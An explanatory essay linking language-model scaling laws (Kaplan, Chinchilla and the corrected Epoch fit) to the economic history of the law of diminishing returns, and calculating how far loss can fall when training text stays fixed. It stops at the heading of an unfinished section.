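# Do returns to training compute flatten when data is fixed? The law of diminishing returns and the conditions behind scaling-law forecasts

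## What a scaling forecast extrapolates: loss, compute, model size and data

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the number of computing operations used to train it, the number of adjustable values inside it and the amount of text it was trained on. Developers measure the error of many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a model they have not built yet. Forecasters of AI progress do much the same over longer ranges, usually plotting error against computation. They also have to consider the law of diminishing returns, the economic principle that adding more of one input while the others stay fixed eventually brings smaller gains, because computing power may keep growing when the supply of text does not.

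### Predicting the next token

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper behind the best-known early scaling curves, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset, collected from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

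In pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answers.

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. Suppose a text continues with the three tokens "on", "the" and "stove", and the model had given them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy, or the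 log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is 10, which means the probabilities of the correct tokens had a geometric mean of 0.1, the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in those terms.

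A scaling forecast extrapolates the loss on text that the model did not train on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens to measure it. The loss depends on which text is used and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.3 in one paper and 2.1 in another may not show which model is better. OpenAI's recently published loss series, for instance, uses held-out text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity on that text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

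No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero. After "She was born in", dozens of continuations make sense, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer picked. In a fitted scaling law, the part of the loss attributed to this unpredictability is the irreducible loss, *E*, which neither compute nor data removes.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, *N*, is how many it has. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The amount of data, *D*, is measured in tokens. Training compute, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

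A simple rule ties the three quantities together:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the derivation in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. To process one token, the computer uses each of the model's *N* parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. The total is about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for *D* tokens.

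For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed count that includes the extra compute for long passages gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* should count only the active ones. The rule can also be inaccurate when some parts of a model run less often than others. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), for example, replaces it with a direct count for a design in which one module runs only once per chunk of text.

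Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to company statements relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

Under this rule, compute is six times the product of model size and data, so a developer can spend ten times the compute on a standard training run only by enlarging the model, processing more tokens, or both. *D* counts every token processed, including repeats, and a token takes as much compute on its fifth reading as on its first. If the stock of text is fixed, a developer with more compute can therefore use it only to train a bigger model or to make more passes over the same text.

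When text is plentiful, the developer has to choose how to divide compute between model size and data, and the advice on this has changed. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size. For ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times larger and only about double the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, or by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They argued that existing large models were weak because developers had enlarged them while keeping the amount of training data constant. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion rather than 280 billion) and four times the data, which kept compute, 6*ND*, the same. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of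 tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that others have since replicated the equal-growth result. The best number of tokens per parameter, however, seems to depend on the quality of the text.

### What happens after pretraining

A pretrained model continues text. To get an assistant that solves problems, developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming and a reward signal reinforces whatever led to good results. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. (This is the same Jared Kaplan as in 2020, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

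Models with similar loss can differ widely in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, 137 against 149. These figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

A forecast of loss is therefore a forecast about the first stage, pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Such a forecast covers less of training now. Loss is still useful for forecasting, and Kaplan recommends it for predicting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but a curve of loss against compute doesn't show everything a finished system can do.

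### A straight line with falling returns

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law in compute, meaning that it was proportional to compute raised to a fixed power:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant *C<sub>c</sub>* depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% whatever the starting point. The table shows this for an invented model that begins at a loss of 3.

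| Compute (units) | Loss | Fall since previous row | Fall per added unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 0.00029 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.23 | 0.000026 |

The values in the third column shrink slowly, but those in the fourth fall quickly. With each tenfold step in compute, an additional unit of compute reduces loss by about one-eleventh as much as in the step before.

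On the usual plot none of this is visible. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

$$\log L = 0.05\,\log C_c - 0.05\,\log C$$

which is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.05. Researchers plot loss and compute on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 unit to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second one costs a thousand times more. Forethought adds a complaint about the published graphs. Their axes are cropped so that the line runs neatly from one corner to the other, and a reader who skips the axis labels cannot tell a steep law from a shallow one. This one is very shallow. Halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took about a million times the compute (2<sup>20</sup>, because 20 is 1 divided by 0.05).

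Whether that is disappointing depends on how much a model improves when its loss falls by a few percent. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute. With an exponent of 0.05, that lowers loss by about 19%, which sounds modest for what Forethought calls a very perceptible leap. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth loss curve could hide such qualitative changes.

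### The condition on the 2020 curves

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws for compute, model size and data, and stated that each holds "when not bottlenecked by the other two." This condition reflects how they ran the experiments. To measure the effect of model size, they trained each model nearly to convergence on their full dataset, which was large enough for all but perhaps the very biggest models. To measure the effect of data, they trained one fairly large model on subsets of different sizes and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling.

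The compute curve is the one that forecasters extend. For each compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss with a "sufficiently large dataset". Every point on the curve therefore represents a run with the right model size for its budget and ample text. The 11% drop in loss from ten times the compute applies when model size and tokens can grow with the budget, and the curve contains no information about runs in which they can't.

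According to the paper, improvement "enters a regime of diminishing returns" if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty. The size of the penalty depends on both variables and can be calculated with a formula. The discussion section uses "diminishing returns" in another sense, that returns diminish with increasing scale simply because the trends are power laws. People arguing about whether scaling has "flattened" often switch between these two claims, and some make a third.

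### Three meanings of "flattening"

The weakest claim is that each added unit of compute gives less improvement than the one before. This is true from the first point onwards in the table above and in every power law with a small exponent. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data, much as a student who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not learn ten times as much from a hundred more. In the comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern agreed, replying that returns had diminished "right from the start" and that AI researchers already knew this in detail because they used the measured curves to design their models.

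A stronger claim is that the curve approaches a floor, a level of loss that more compute will not get below. The irreducible loss is one such floor, and developers include it in their forecasts. According to Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law plus an irreducible term to much smaller training runs.

A floor can be hard to spot from early results. Suppose a loss curve has a floor at 2, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance to it. Starting from 3, the loss falls to 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and 2.06. For the first two steps, this loss is lower than that of the power law in the table. The two are nearly equal at a thousand units of compute, and after that the power law gives the lower loss. The floor can be detected from the percentage fall per step, which shrinks from 17% to 10%, 6% and 3%, while the power law's stays at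 11%.

"Diminishing returns" can also mean that results were worse than the trend predicted. Gwern reserves the term for this case in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, defining it as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws." The reports that prompted Sumner's post may have described such a case. They said that an OpenAI model with the internal name Orion had missed its targets. Gwern pointed out that the training run might have gone wrong, that it might have used a smaller increase in compute than outsiders assumed, or that the loss might have matched the prediction while the scores on practical tests did not.

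If unique data, meaning the distinct tokens available, stops growing while compute continues to grow, the loss might settle at a data-limited floor above the irreducible loss. The question is how far above it the floor would be and how soon training would reach it. Diminishing returns alone don't show whether such a floor exists, because each additional unit of compute would reduce the loss by less than the last even with unlimited text. A forecast that extends the 2020 line into a period of scarce text could well predict a lower loss than models achieve. That shortfall would not refute the scaling law, because the line was fitted only to runs with ample text.

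## The law of diminishing returns and its condition that other inputs stay fixed

Economists studied the case of one growing input and one fixed input long before language models existed, usually with a field as their example. Under the modern form of the law of diminishing returns, if a producer keeps adding equal amounts of one input while every other input and the method of production stay the same, then beyond some point each addition raises output by less than the one before.

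The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. Suppose a harvest *Y* depends on labour *L* and land *T* through some function *F*. For very small additions, the marginal product of labour is a partial derivative:

$$MP_L = \frac{\partial F(L,T)}{\partial L}$$

A partial derivative measures how output responds when *L* changes and *T* doesn't, so the condition about other inputs is part of the definition. The method of farming is the function *F* itself, and it must not change either. Under the law, there is some amount of labour *L*\* beyond which the marginal product falls:

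$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial L^2} < 0 \quad \text{for } L > L^*$$

The table gives invented numbers for a field of fixed size.

| Workers | Wheat (tonnes) | Marginal product | Wheat per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 17 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 3.0 |

The second worker adds more than the first, because two people can share jobs that one person does badly alone. From the third worker on, each adds less than the one before, and the sixth adds nothing, but the total harvest never falls. A farmer who stopped at two workers because returns were about to diminish would lose half the wheat the field could grow.

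Later workers add less partly because each has a smaller share of the land to work on. The Italian economist Piero Sraffa argued in 1925 that returns decline because a farmer who can't get more land picks the most productive uses of labour first, not because of a law of nature. Sraffa also doubted the rising stage at the top of the table, since a lone worker with too much land can usually leave part of it idle. By farming only a third of the field, that worker should harvest 4.7 tonnes rather than 3, the same as each member of a team of three working the whole field.

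### From Turgot to a law for any input

Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, a French official who later became finance minister, described the law in 1767 while commenting on a prize essay about taxation. He objected to the assumption that a farm's product stays in fixed proportion to what the farmer spends. In the translation given in Mises Daily's *The Brilliance of Turgot*, he wrote that nobody could assume that "double the advances will yield double the product" ("advances" are the farmer's outlay). Turgot compared the soil to a spring under a growing pile of weights. The first weights hardly move it, and the next ones press it down easily. After that, weights that once pushed it down an inch "will now scarcely move it by a hair's breadth", as quoted in McGraw Hill's *Origin of the Idea*. Turgot also believed that production had a maximum that no outlay could exceed, which is not part of the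 modern law.

Historians disagree about who else recognised the law early, partly because it has two versions. Argemí (2002), in *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy*, distinguishes the extensive margin, where farmers bring worse land into use, from the intensive margin, where they put more labour or capital into the same land. Land is fixed only at the intensive margin. Argemí credits the extensive version to the Scottish writer James Anderson in 1777. Cannan, in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892), denies that Anderson taught the law, because Anderson expected extra labour on the soil to bring at least a proportionate return. Both can be right if Anderson understood that land varies in quality but not that returns diminish when a farmer works the same land harder.

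The case of Thomas Malthus is less clear. McGraw Hill quotes a passage in which Malthus observed that once people occupy all the fertile land, more food can come only from improving it, and that this source must gradually shrink. Argemí also finds diminishing returns in a later edition of Malthus's essay on population, but Cannan says that readers who look for the law in the essay will be disappointed. The passage McGraw Hill quotes partly supports Cannan, because it concerns how much the food supply can grow from year to year, with improvements included, rather than what an extra worker adds when the method stays the same.

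The law took its classical form in February 1815, while Parliament was arguing about grain prices. *On the Origin of the Theory of Rent in Economics* dates Malthus's *Grounds for an Opinion* to 10 February, Edward West's essay on capital and land to 13 February and Robert Torrens's essay on the corn trade to 24 February. David Ricardo's essay on profits appeared in the same few weeks. West argued that each equal addition of work on the land brings a smaller return. Ricardo wrote to Malthus on 9 March that West's views "agree very much with my own", according to the introduction to a 1905 reprint of West's *The Application of Capital to Land*.

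Ricardo gave a numerical example of both margins in his *Principles* of 1817. Equal amounts of capital and labour yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain on three grades of land. Doubling the capital and labour on the best land might add only 85 quarters. A farmer would then do that before cultivating the third grade.

Later economists applied the law to fixed inputs other than land. If labour is fixed and a landowner adds acres, the extra acres eventually add less and less output, as do extra machines in a workshop of fixed size. In this general form, the law can cover training compute added to a fixed stock of text. In *Retrospectives*, a survey of the law's history, Brue (1993) concludes that even the economists most responsible for the law defined it loosely, offered weak proofs and rarely produced evidence.

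### Returns to scale and technical change

The law concerns one input. Returns to scale describe what happens when all the inputs grow in the same proportion, and the two can behave quite differently. Take the function

$$Y = \sqrt{LT}$$

With 100 units of labour and 100 of land, output is 100. Doubling both gives √(200 × 200), or 200. Output doubles whenever both inputs double, so returns to scale are constant. Doubling labour alone gives only 141, and to double output with labour alone takes four times as much of it. The marginal product of labour is

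$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{L}}$$

which falls from 0.5 at 100 units of labour to 0.25 at 400. Returns to scale can even increase while returns to each input diminish. If *Y* = *L*<sup>0.7</sup>*T*<sup>0.7</sup>, doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2.6, and doubling one of them multiplies it by 1.6.

Kaplan and colleagues' curve of loss against compute is closer to a measurement of returns to scale, because model size and data both grew with compute. Its shrinking gains are therefore not an example of the law of diminishing returns. Under that law, the gains would shrink further if either model size or data stopped growing.

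Technical change is different again. Put a number *A* in front of the function to stand for the state of farming knowledge:

$$Y = A\sqrt{LT}$$

Adding labour moves the farm along a curve, while a rise in *A* lifts the whole curve. Fifty years of harvest records reflect both changes, so output per worker can rise for decades even though, in any one year, an extra worker would have added less than the last.

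### Speed, ceilings and attempts at proof

The law implies very little about particular cases. In *Human Action*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises wrote that it establishes only that some best combination of inputs exists, and that only experience can answer the other questions. In one of his examples, colouring a piece of wool to a particular shade takes a definite amount of dye. Any more is useless, so the marginal product drops abruptly to zero. The German chemist Justus Liebig thought plant nutrients worked in much the same way. Argemí quotes him as saying that if the soil lacks one of them, the others can't produce a properly developed plant.

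The next table compares three production functions with land fixed at 100 units. All three have constant returns to scale.

| Labour | √(*LT*) | 2*LT*/(*L*+*T*) | Smaller of *L* and *T* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 188 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 198 | 100 |

Under the square-root function, the marginal product falls from the start, but output has no ceiling. Under the middle function, output approaches 200 but never reaches it. Under the last one, each unit of labour adds the same amount of output up to 100 units, and further units add nothing. (The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1, ½ and 0 for these functions.) At 100 units of labour, the first two functions give the same output and the same marginal product, 0.5, so a ceiling on harvests can be as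 hard to spot early as a floor under the loss.

Some economists tried to establish the law by logic alone. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued as follows in 1909. Suppose *A* workers on *B* acres produce *P*. (This *A* is a number of workers, not the state of knowledge.) Half the workers on half the land should produce *P*/2, and the idle half will grow some grass or timber by itself, worth *p*/2. Output per worker used to be *P*/*A*, and it is now

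$$\frac{P/2 + p/2}{A/2} = \frac{P+p}{A}$$

which is larger. With fewer workers on the same land, each produces more, so adding workers must lower output per worker.

The mathematician Karl Menger criticized this argument in a talk in Vienna in December 1935, which he published the following year. He became interested after Mises told him that economists could prove the law. Menger accepted that Wicksell's assumptions lead to a falling average product, but pointed out that they don't lead to a falling marginal product, which is what matters when a farmer decides whether to hire one more person. For example, suppose a meadow grows 10 tonnes of hay untended, and each worker adds 2 tonnes. Output is 12, 14 and 16 tonnes with one, two and three workers. Output per worker falls from 12 to 7 to 5.3 tonnes, while the marginal product stays at 2 tonnes.

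The average product can also rise while the marginal product falls. In the wheat table, the third worker adds less than the second, yet wheat per worker rises from 4.5 to 4.7 tonnes. If the marginal product falls from the first unit onward, the average falls too.

Menger also rejected the flower-pot argument, still popular in textbooks, which holds that if returns did not diminish, farmers could grow the world's food in a flower pot. Because that is absurd, a pot's output must have a ceiling, and a ceiling does rule out a marginal product that stays constant forever. But it doesn't follow that every addition of labour past some point brings less than the one before. Diminishing returns also don't rule out the absurd harvest. If a pot's output grew with the square root of labour, each addition would bring less than the last, yet enough labour would still produce the world's food.

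Mises argued in *Epistemological Problems of Economics* that without the law nobody could explain why farmers want more land. Marshall had similarly observed in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that farmers can't get rich by giving up most of their land and concentrating their capital and labour on the rest. This is decent evidence that output doesn't grow in proportion to labour on fixed land. But the meadow's owner would also want more land, because each acre grows hay untended, so wanting more land is compatible with a constant marginal product of labour.

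*Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, a study of talks at the Viennese economic society where Menger spoke, reports that he found the existing proofs of the law invalid and called for empirical tests. He added that a law without a proof may still be true. The American economist Ronald Shephard proved versions of the law in 1970, but from assumptions about technology that he admitted were "contrived to obtain the result." So for any particular pair of inputs, whether labour and land or compute and text, someone has to measure how returns behave.

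### The unit of output

Whether returns diminish also depends on how output is measured. If output in tonnes grows as the square root of labour, output in squared tonnes grows in proportion to labour, so returns are constant. In cubed tonnes, returns increase. This matters little for wheat, because tonnes are an obvious unit and two one-tonne heaps make a two-tonne heap. Marshall still found it necessary to specify that the law refers to the quantity of produce and not its exchange value. A large harvest can lower the price so far that farmers earn less from more grain.

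Loss has no such obvious unit. In the 2020 power law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so 1/*L*<sup>20</sup> (with *L* now standing for loss) is proportional to compute. By that measure, language models have shown constant returns. Nobody would choose this unit, but measures that people do care about, such as the share of programming tasks a model completes or what customers will pay for it, could also rise faster or slower than loss falls.

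Some findings survive a change of unit. If more compute leaves the loss exactly where it was, it leaves every quantity calculated from the loss where it was too. If a method can't get the loss below 2, no rescaling will produce a model with a loss of 1.9. The rate at which one input can replace another also stays the same. Rescale output by any increasing function *g*, and the factor *g*′ cancels:

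$$\frac{g'(F)\,\partial F/\partial L}{g'(F)\,\partial F/\partial T} = \frac{\partial F/\partial L}{\partial F/\partial T}$$

So it makes more sense to ask whether fixed data limits how far more compute can lower the loss, and how much compute could replace a missing token, than to ask whether returns diminish.

### Two kinds of "other things equal"

Economists usually state the law's condition with the Latin phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Marshall used the phrase to describe setting disturbing causes aside for a while. Philosophers of science have since distinguished two conditions that the phrase covers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) calls comparative and exclusive.

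A comparative clause requires other factors to be the same in the two situations being compared. For example, a higher blood alcohol level makes a driver more likely to crash, whether the roads are icy or dry, as long as they are the same for the drunk driver and the sober one. An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses only if no force other than the sun's pulls on them noticeably. Even a constant pull from elsewhere would distort the ellipse.

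The law of diminishing returns mostly needs a comparative clause. For example, two fields might have the same size, seed, tools and weather, and differ only in how many people work them. If a hailstorm flattens both fields, the weather is still the same for both, but the difference in harvest disappears. Ruling out such cases also requires an exclusive clause. For training runs, the comparative clause requires the same dataset and architecture, and the exclusive clause excludes runs ruined by a software bug.

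A law with an exclusive clause says that all As are Bs unless something interferes. If its users won't list what counts as interference, they can explain away every exception, and the law becomes worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as the central problem for such laws. The law of diminishing returns is less exposed to this problem if its users name the fixed inputs in advance. It can then be tested in the way the encyclopedia describes for comparative laws. An experimenter divides plots at random into two groups, adds labour to one group and compares the harvests. To see whether returns diminish, the experimenter needs at least three levels of labour, so that the gain from one increase can be compared with the gain from the next.

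The comparative clause, as the encyclopedia defines it, covers only factors that the growing input does not itself influence. Suppose a larger workforce leads farmers to invent a better crop rotation. The rotation is then a result of the extra labour, and the clause doesn't hold it still, though the partial derivative does. The full effect of more labour, with land fixed and knowledge *A* free to respond, has two terms:

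$$\frac{dY}{dL} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial L} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial A}\frac{dA}{dL}$$

The law applies only to the first term. Romer (1990) examined a case like this, in which the growing input was investment in physical capital. The regressions linked more investment to a lower marginal product of capital. The estimates weren't precise enough to rule out some effect of investment on technology, but any such effect was too small to fully offset the diminishing returns. An input can therefore improve the others and still have diminishing returns, and how much the improvements offset them has to be measured.

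### The forecast of scarce food

Malthus and Ricardo built a forecast on the law. They expected that as population grew, farmers would turn to worse land and put more labour into the land they already had. Each extra tonne of food would take more work than the last. Wages would have to rise to cover the cost of food, profits would fall, and in Ricardo's version investment would eventually stop. Patten, in *Malthus and Ricardo* (1889), describes how unwelcome these conclusions were, because each person's share would shrink and a growing part of that smaller share would go in rent to landlords, whose income did not depend on their working.

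Ricardo wrote in his *Principles* that better machinery and discoveries in agriculture would check the fall in profits from time to time, but he expected the fall to resume. John Stuart Mill gave improvement a larger role in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He stated the law for a given state of agricultural skill and knowledge, and described an opposing force he called the progress of civilisation, which included better farming, roads, railways and education. For Mill, whether food took more or less labour to produce depended on whether population or improvement was growing faster. Marshall still thought that improvements could only hold the law in check for a time, and that it "must ultimately become irresistible" if demand kept growing. His prediction about how long improvement can last doesn't follow from the law.

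So far, improvements in farming have far outweighed diminishing returns. English farmers in Ricardo's day harvested a little over 20 bushels of wheat per acre, or roughly 1.5 tonnes per hectare. British farms now average around 8 tonnes. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world cereal yield at about 1.35 tonnes per hectare in 1961 and a little over 4 in the early 2020s, with only about an eighth more land under cereals. Cereal production per person rose by about a third over the same years, even though the population grew from about 3 billion to 8 billion.

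Argemí's history describes how the early part of this happened. Under the old three-field system, a third of the land lay fallow each year to recover. The Norfolk rotation replaced the fallow year with a fodder crop such as turnips and added legumes, which put nitrogen back into the soil. A farmer with 90 acres could now plant all 90 each year instead of 60. The new rotations needed more labour, so labour and method were changing together. Guano, bones and chemical fertilisers then made rotation largely unnecessary, and machines later replaced most of the workers. Farming employed about a third of Britain's workforce in the early nineteenth century and employs about 1% today, so for much of the period yields rose while fewer people worked the land.

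The function *Y* = *A*√(*LT*) shows why none of this is evidence against the law. If the number of workers doubles while land and method stay the same, the harvest grows by 41% and the harvest per worker falls by 29%, much as Ricardo feared. If *A* also rises by 41%, the harvest per worker doesn't change. If *A* doubles, the harvest per worker rises by 41%. In all three cases, each additional worker adds less than the one before if knowledge is held fixed. To keep output per worker steady on fixed land, *A* has to grow about half as fast as the workforce, and it grew much faster than that.

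The yield figures don't confirm the law either, because farmers never held the other inputs fixed. The figures do refute the forecast's other premise, that farming methods would stay the same or improve too slowly to matter. Anyone who argues from diminishing returns to a slowdown in AI needs a similar premise about data and algorithms, and separate evidence for it.

Forecasters have since repeated the agricultural argument. According to Nordhaus (1992), the original *Limits to Growth* study of 1972 focused on the questions of Malthus and Ricardo, including diminishing returns to labour on fixed land, and concluded that the world economy faced too many constraints at once to escape them all. The study added many more fixed factors to Ricardo's one, and each needed its own evidence that it would stay fixed.

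## What the fitted formulas imply when data stops growing

Extra compute can increase several different inputs, whereas an extra farm worker adds only labour. With a fixed stock of text, a developer can use more compute to train a larger model, make more passes over the same text, or adopt a training method with more operations per token. Each use has its own marginal product, so compute has no single rate of return on fixed data.

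The best-known formulas assume one training method and text that the model reads only once. Under these assumptions, the only way to use extra compute when data is fixed is to train a larger model. Researchers later fitted formulas for repeated text to separate experiments.

### The additive formula and its corrected constants

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann's team fitted the final loss of its runs with

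$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss. The term with *N* is the loss due to the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. The term with *D* is the loss due to training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are positive fitted constants. No run used up its corpus, so *D* measured both the amount of text and the length of training.

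The published constants turned out to be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot. Their refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, which leaves out five outliers, changes all five constants:

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
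| *α* | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| *β* | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, which is about what the corrected constants imply.

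The correction cuts the estimated increase in loss from having only a trillion tokens by almost half. At that size, the data term is 0.157 with the original constants and 0.085 with the corrected ones. The new constants are also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent, 0.03 for *E*, and more than half the estimate for *B*.

### When data grows with compute

To find the best split of a compute budget, replace *D* with *C*/6*N*:

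$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger model shrinks the middle term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the last one. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this condition with *C* = 6*ND* makes the best *N* proportional to *C*<sup>*β*/(*α*+*β*)</sup> and the best *D* proportional to *C*<sup>*α*/(*α*+*β*)</sup>. With the corrected constants, these exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so model size and data should grow at almost the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this advice still holds under a range of changes to the original analysis.

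Putting the best *N* and *D* back into the formula makes both terms shrink with the same power of compute. This gives a law in compute alone, as Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, also derives:

$$L(C) = E + K C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With the corrected constants and *C* in FLOP, *κ* is about 0.178 and *K* is about 2,700. Halving the distance between the loss and *E* takes 2<sup>1/*κ*</sup>, or about 49, times the compute. *κ* is larger than the exponent of 0.050 in the 2020 power law because it applies only to the loss above *E*, not to the whole loss.

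### When data stays fixed

Now hold *D* at some value *D*<sub>0</sub>. All additional compute goes into model size, so *N* = *C*/6*D*<sub>0</sub> and

$$L(C) = E + \frac{B}{D_0^{\beta}} + A\left(\frac{6D_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As compute grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches *E* + *B*/*D*<sub>0</sub><sup>*β*</sup>, the data-limited floor for a model that reads the text once.

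Take a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, this split is almost exactly the best one for its budget. With the corrected constants, its loss is

$$1.8172 + 0.0916 + 0.0850 \approx 1.994$$

The table compares two ways of spending more compute from there.

| Compute | Tokens if balanced | Loss if balanced | Parameters with 1 trillion tokens | Loss with 1 trillion tokens |
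| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 1 trillion | 1.994 | 50 billion | 1.994 |
| 10× | 3.0 trillion | 1.934 | 500 billion | 1.943 |
| 100× | 9.1 trillion | 1.895 | 5 trillion | 1.921 |
| 1,000× | 28 trillion | 1.869 | 50 trillion | 1.911 |
| 10,000× | 86 trillion | 1.851 | 500 trillion | 1.906 |
| Limit | | 1.817 | | 1.902 |

Fixing the data makes little difference at first. If compute doubles, the loss is only 0.001 higher than it would be with balanced scaling, because at the balanced point a little extra compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or tokens. The gap widens as the model grows relative to its data. With a hundred times the compute, enlarging only the model brings about three-quarters of the improvement that balanced scaling would. Another 1% of compute would then lower the loss nearly five times as much if it could go into fresh tokens rather than more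 parameters.

The floor can also be expressed in compute. Balanced scaling reaches a loss of 1.902 with about 60 times the starting budget. So on this trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model is worth no more than a sixtyfold increase in balanced compute. For a run that starts exactly at the balanced point, the multiple is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

or about 56. (The example has slightly more text than the exact optimum.) Neither *E* nor the size of the starting run affects this number, so under this formula it is the same whenever the text stops growing. It is sensitive to the exponents, though. If both were 0.40 it would be 32, and if both were 0.32 it would be 76.

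### Why there is a floor

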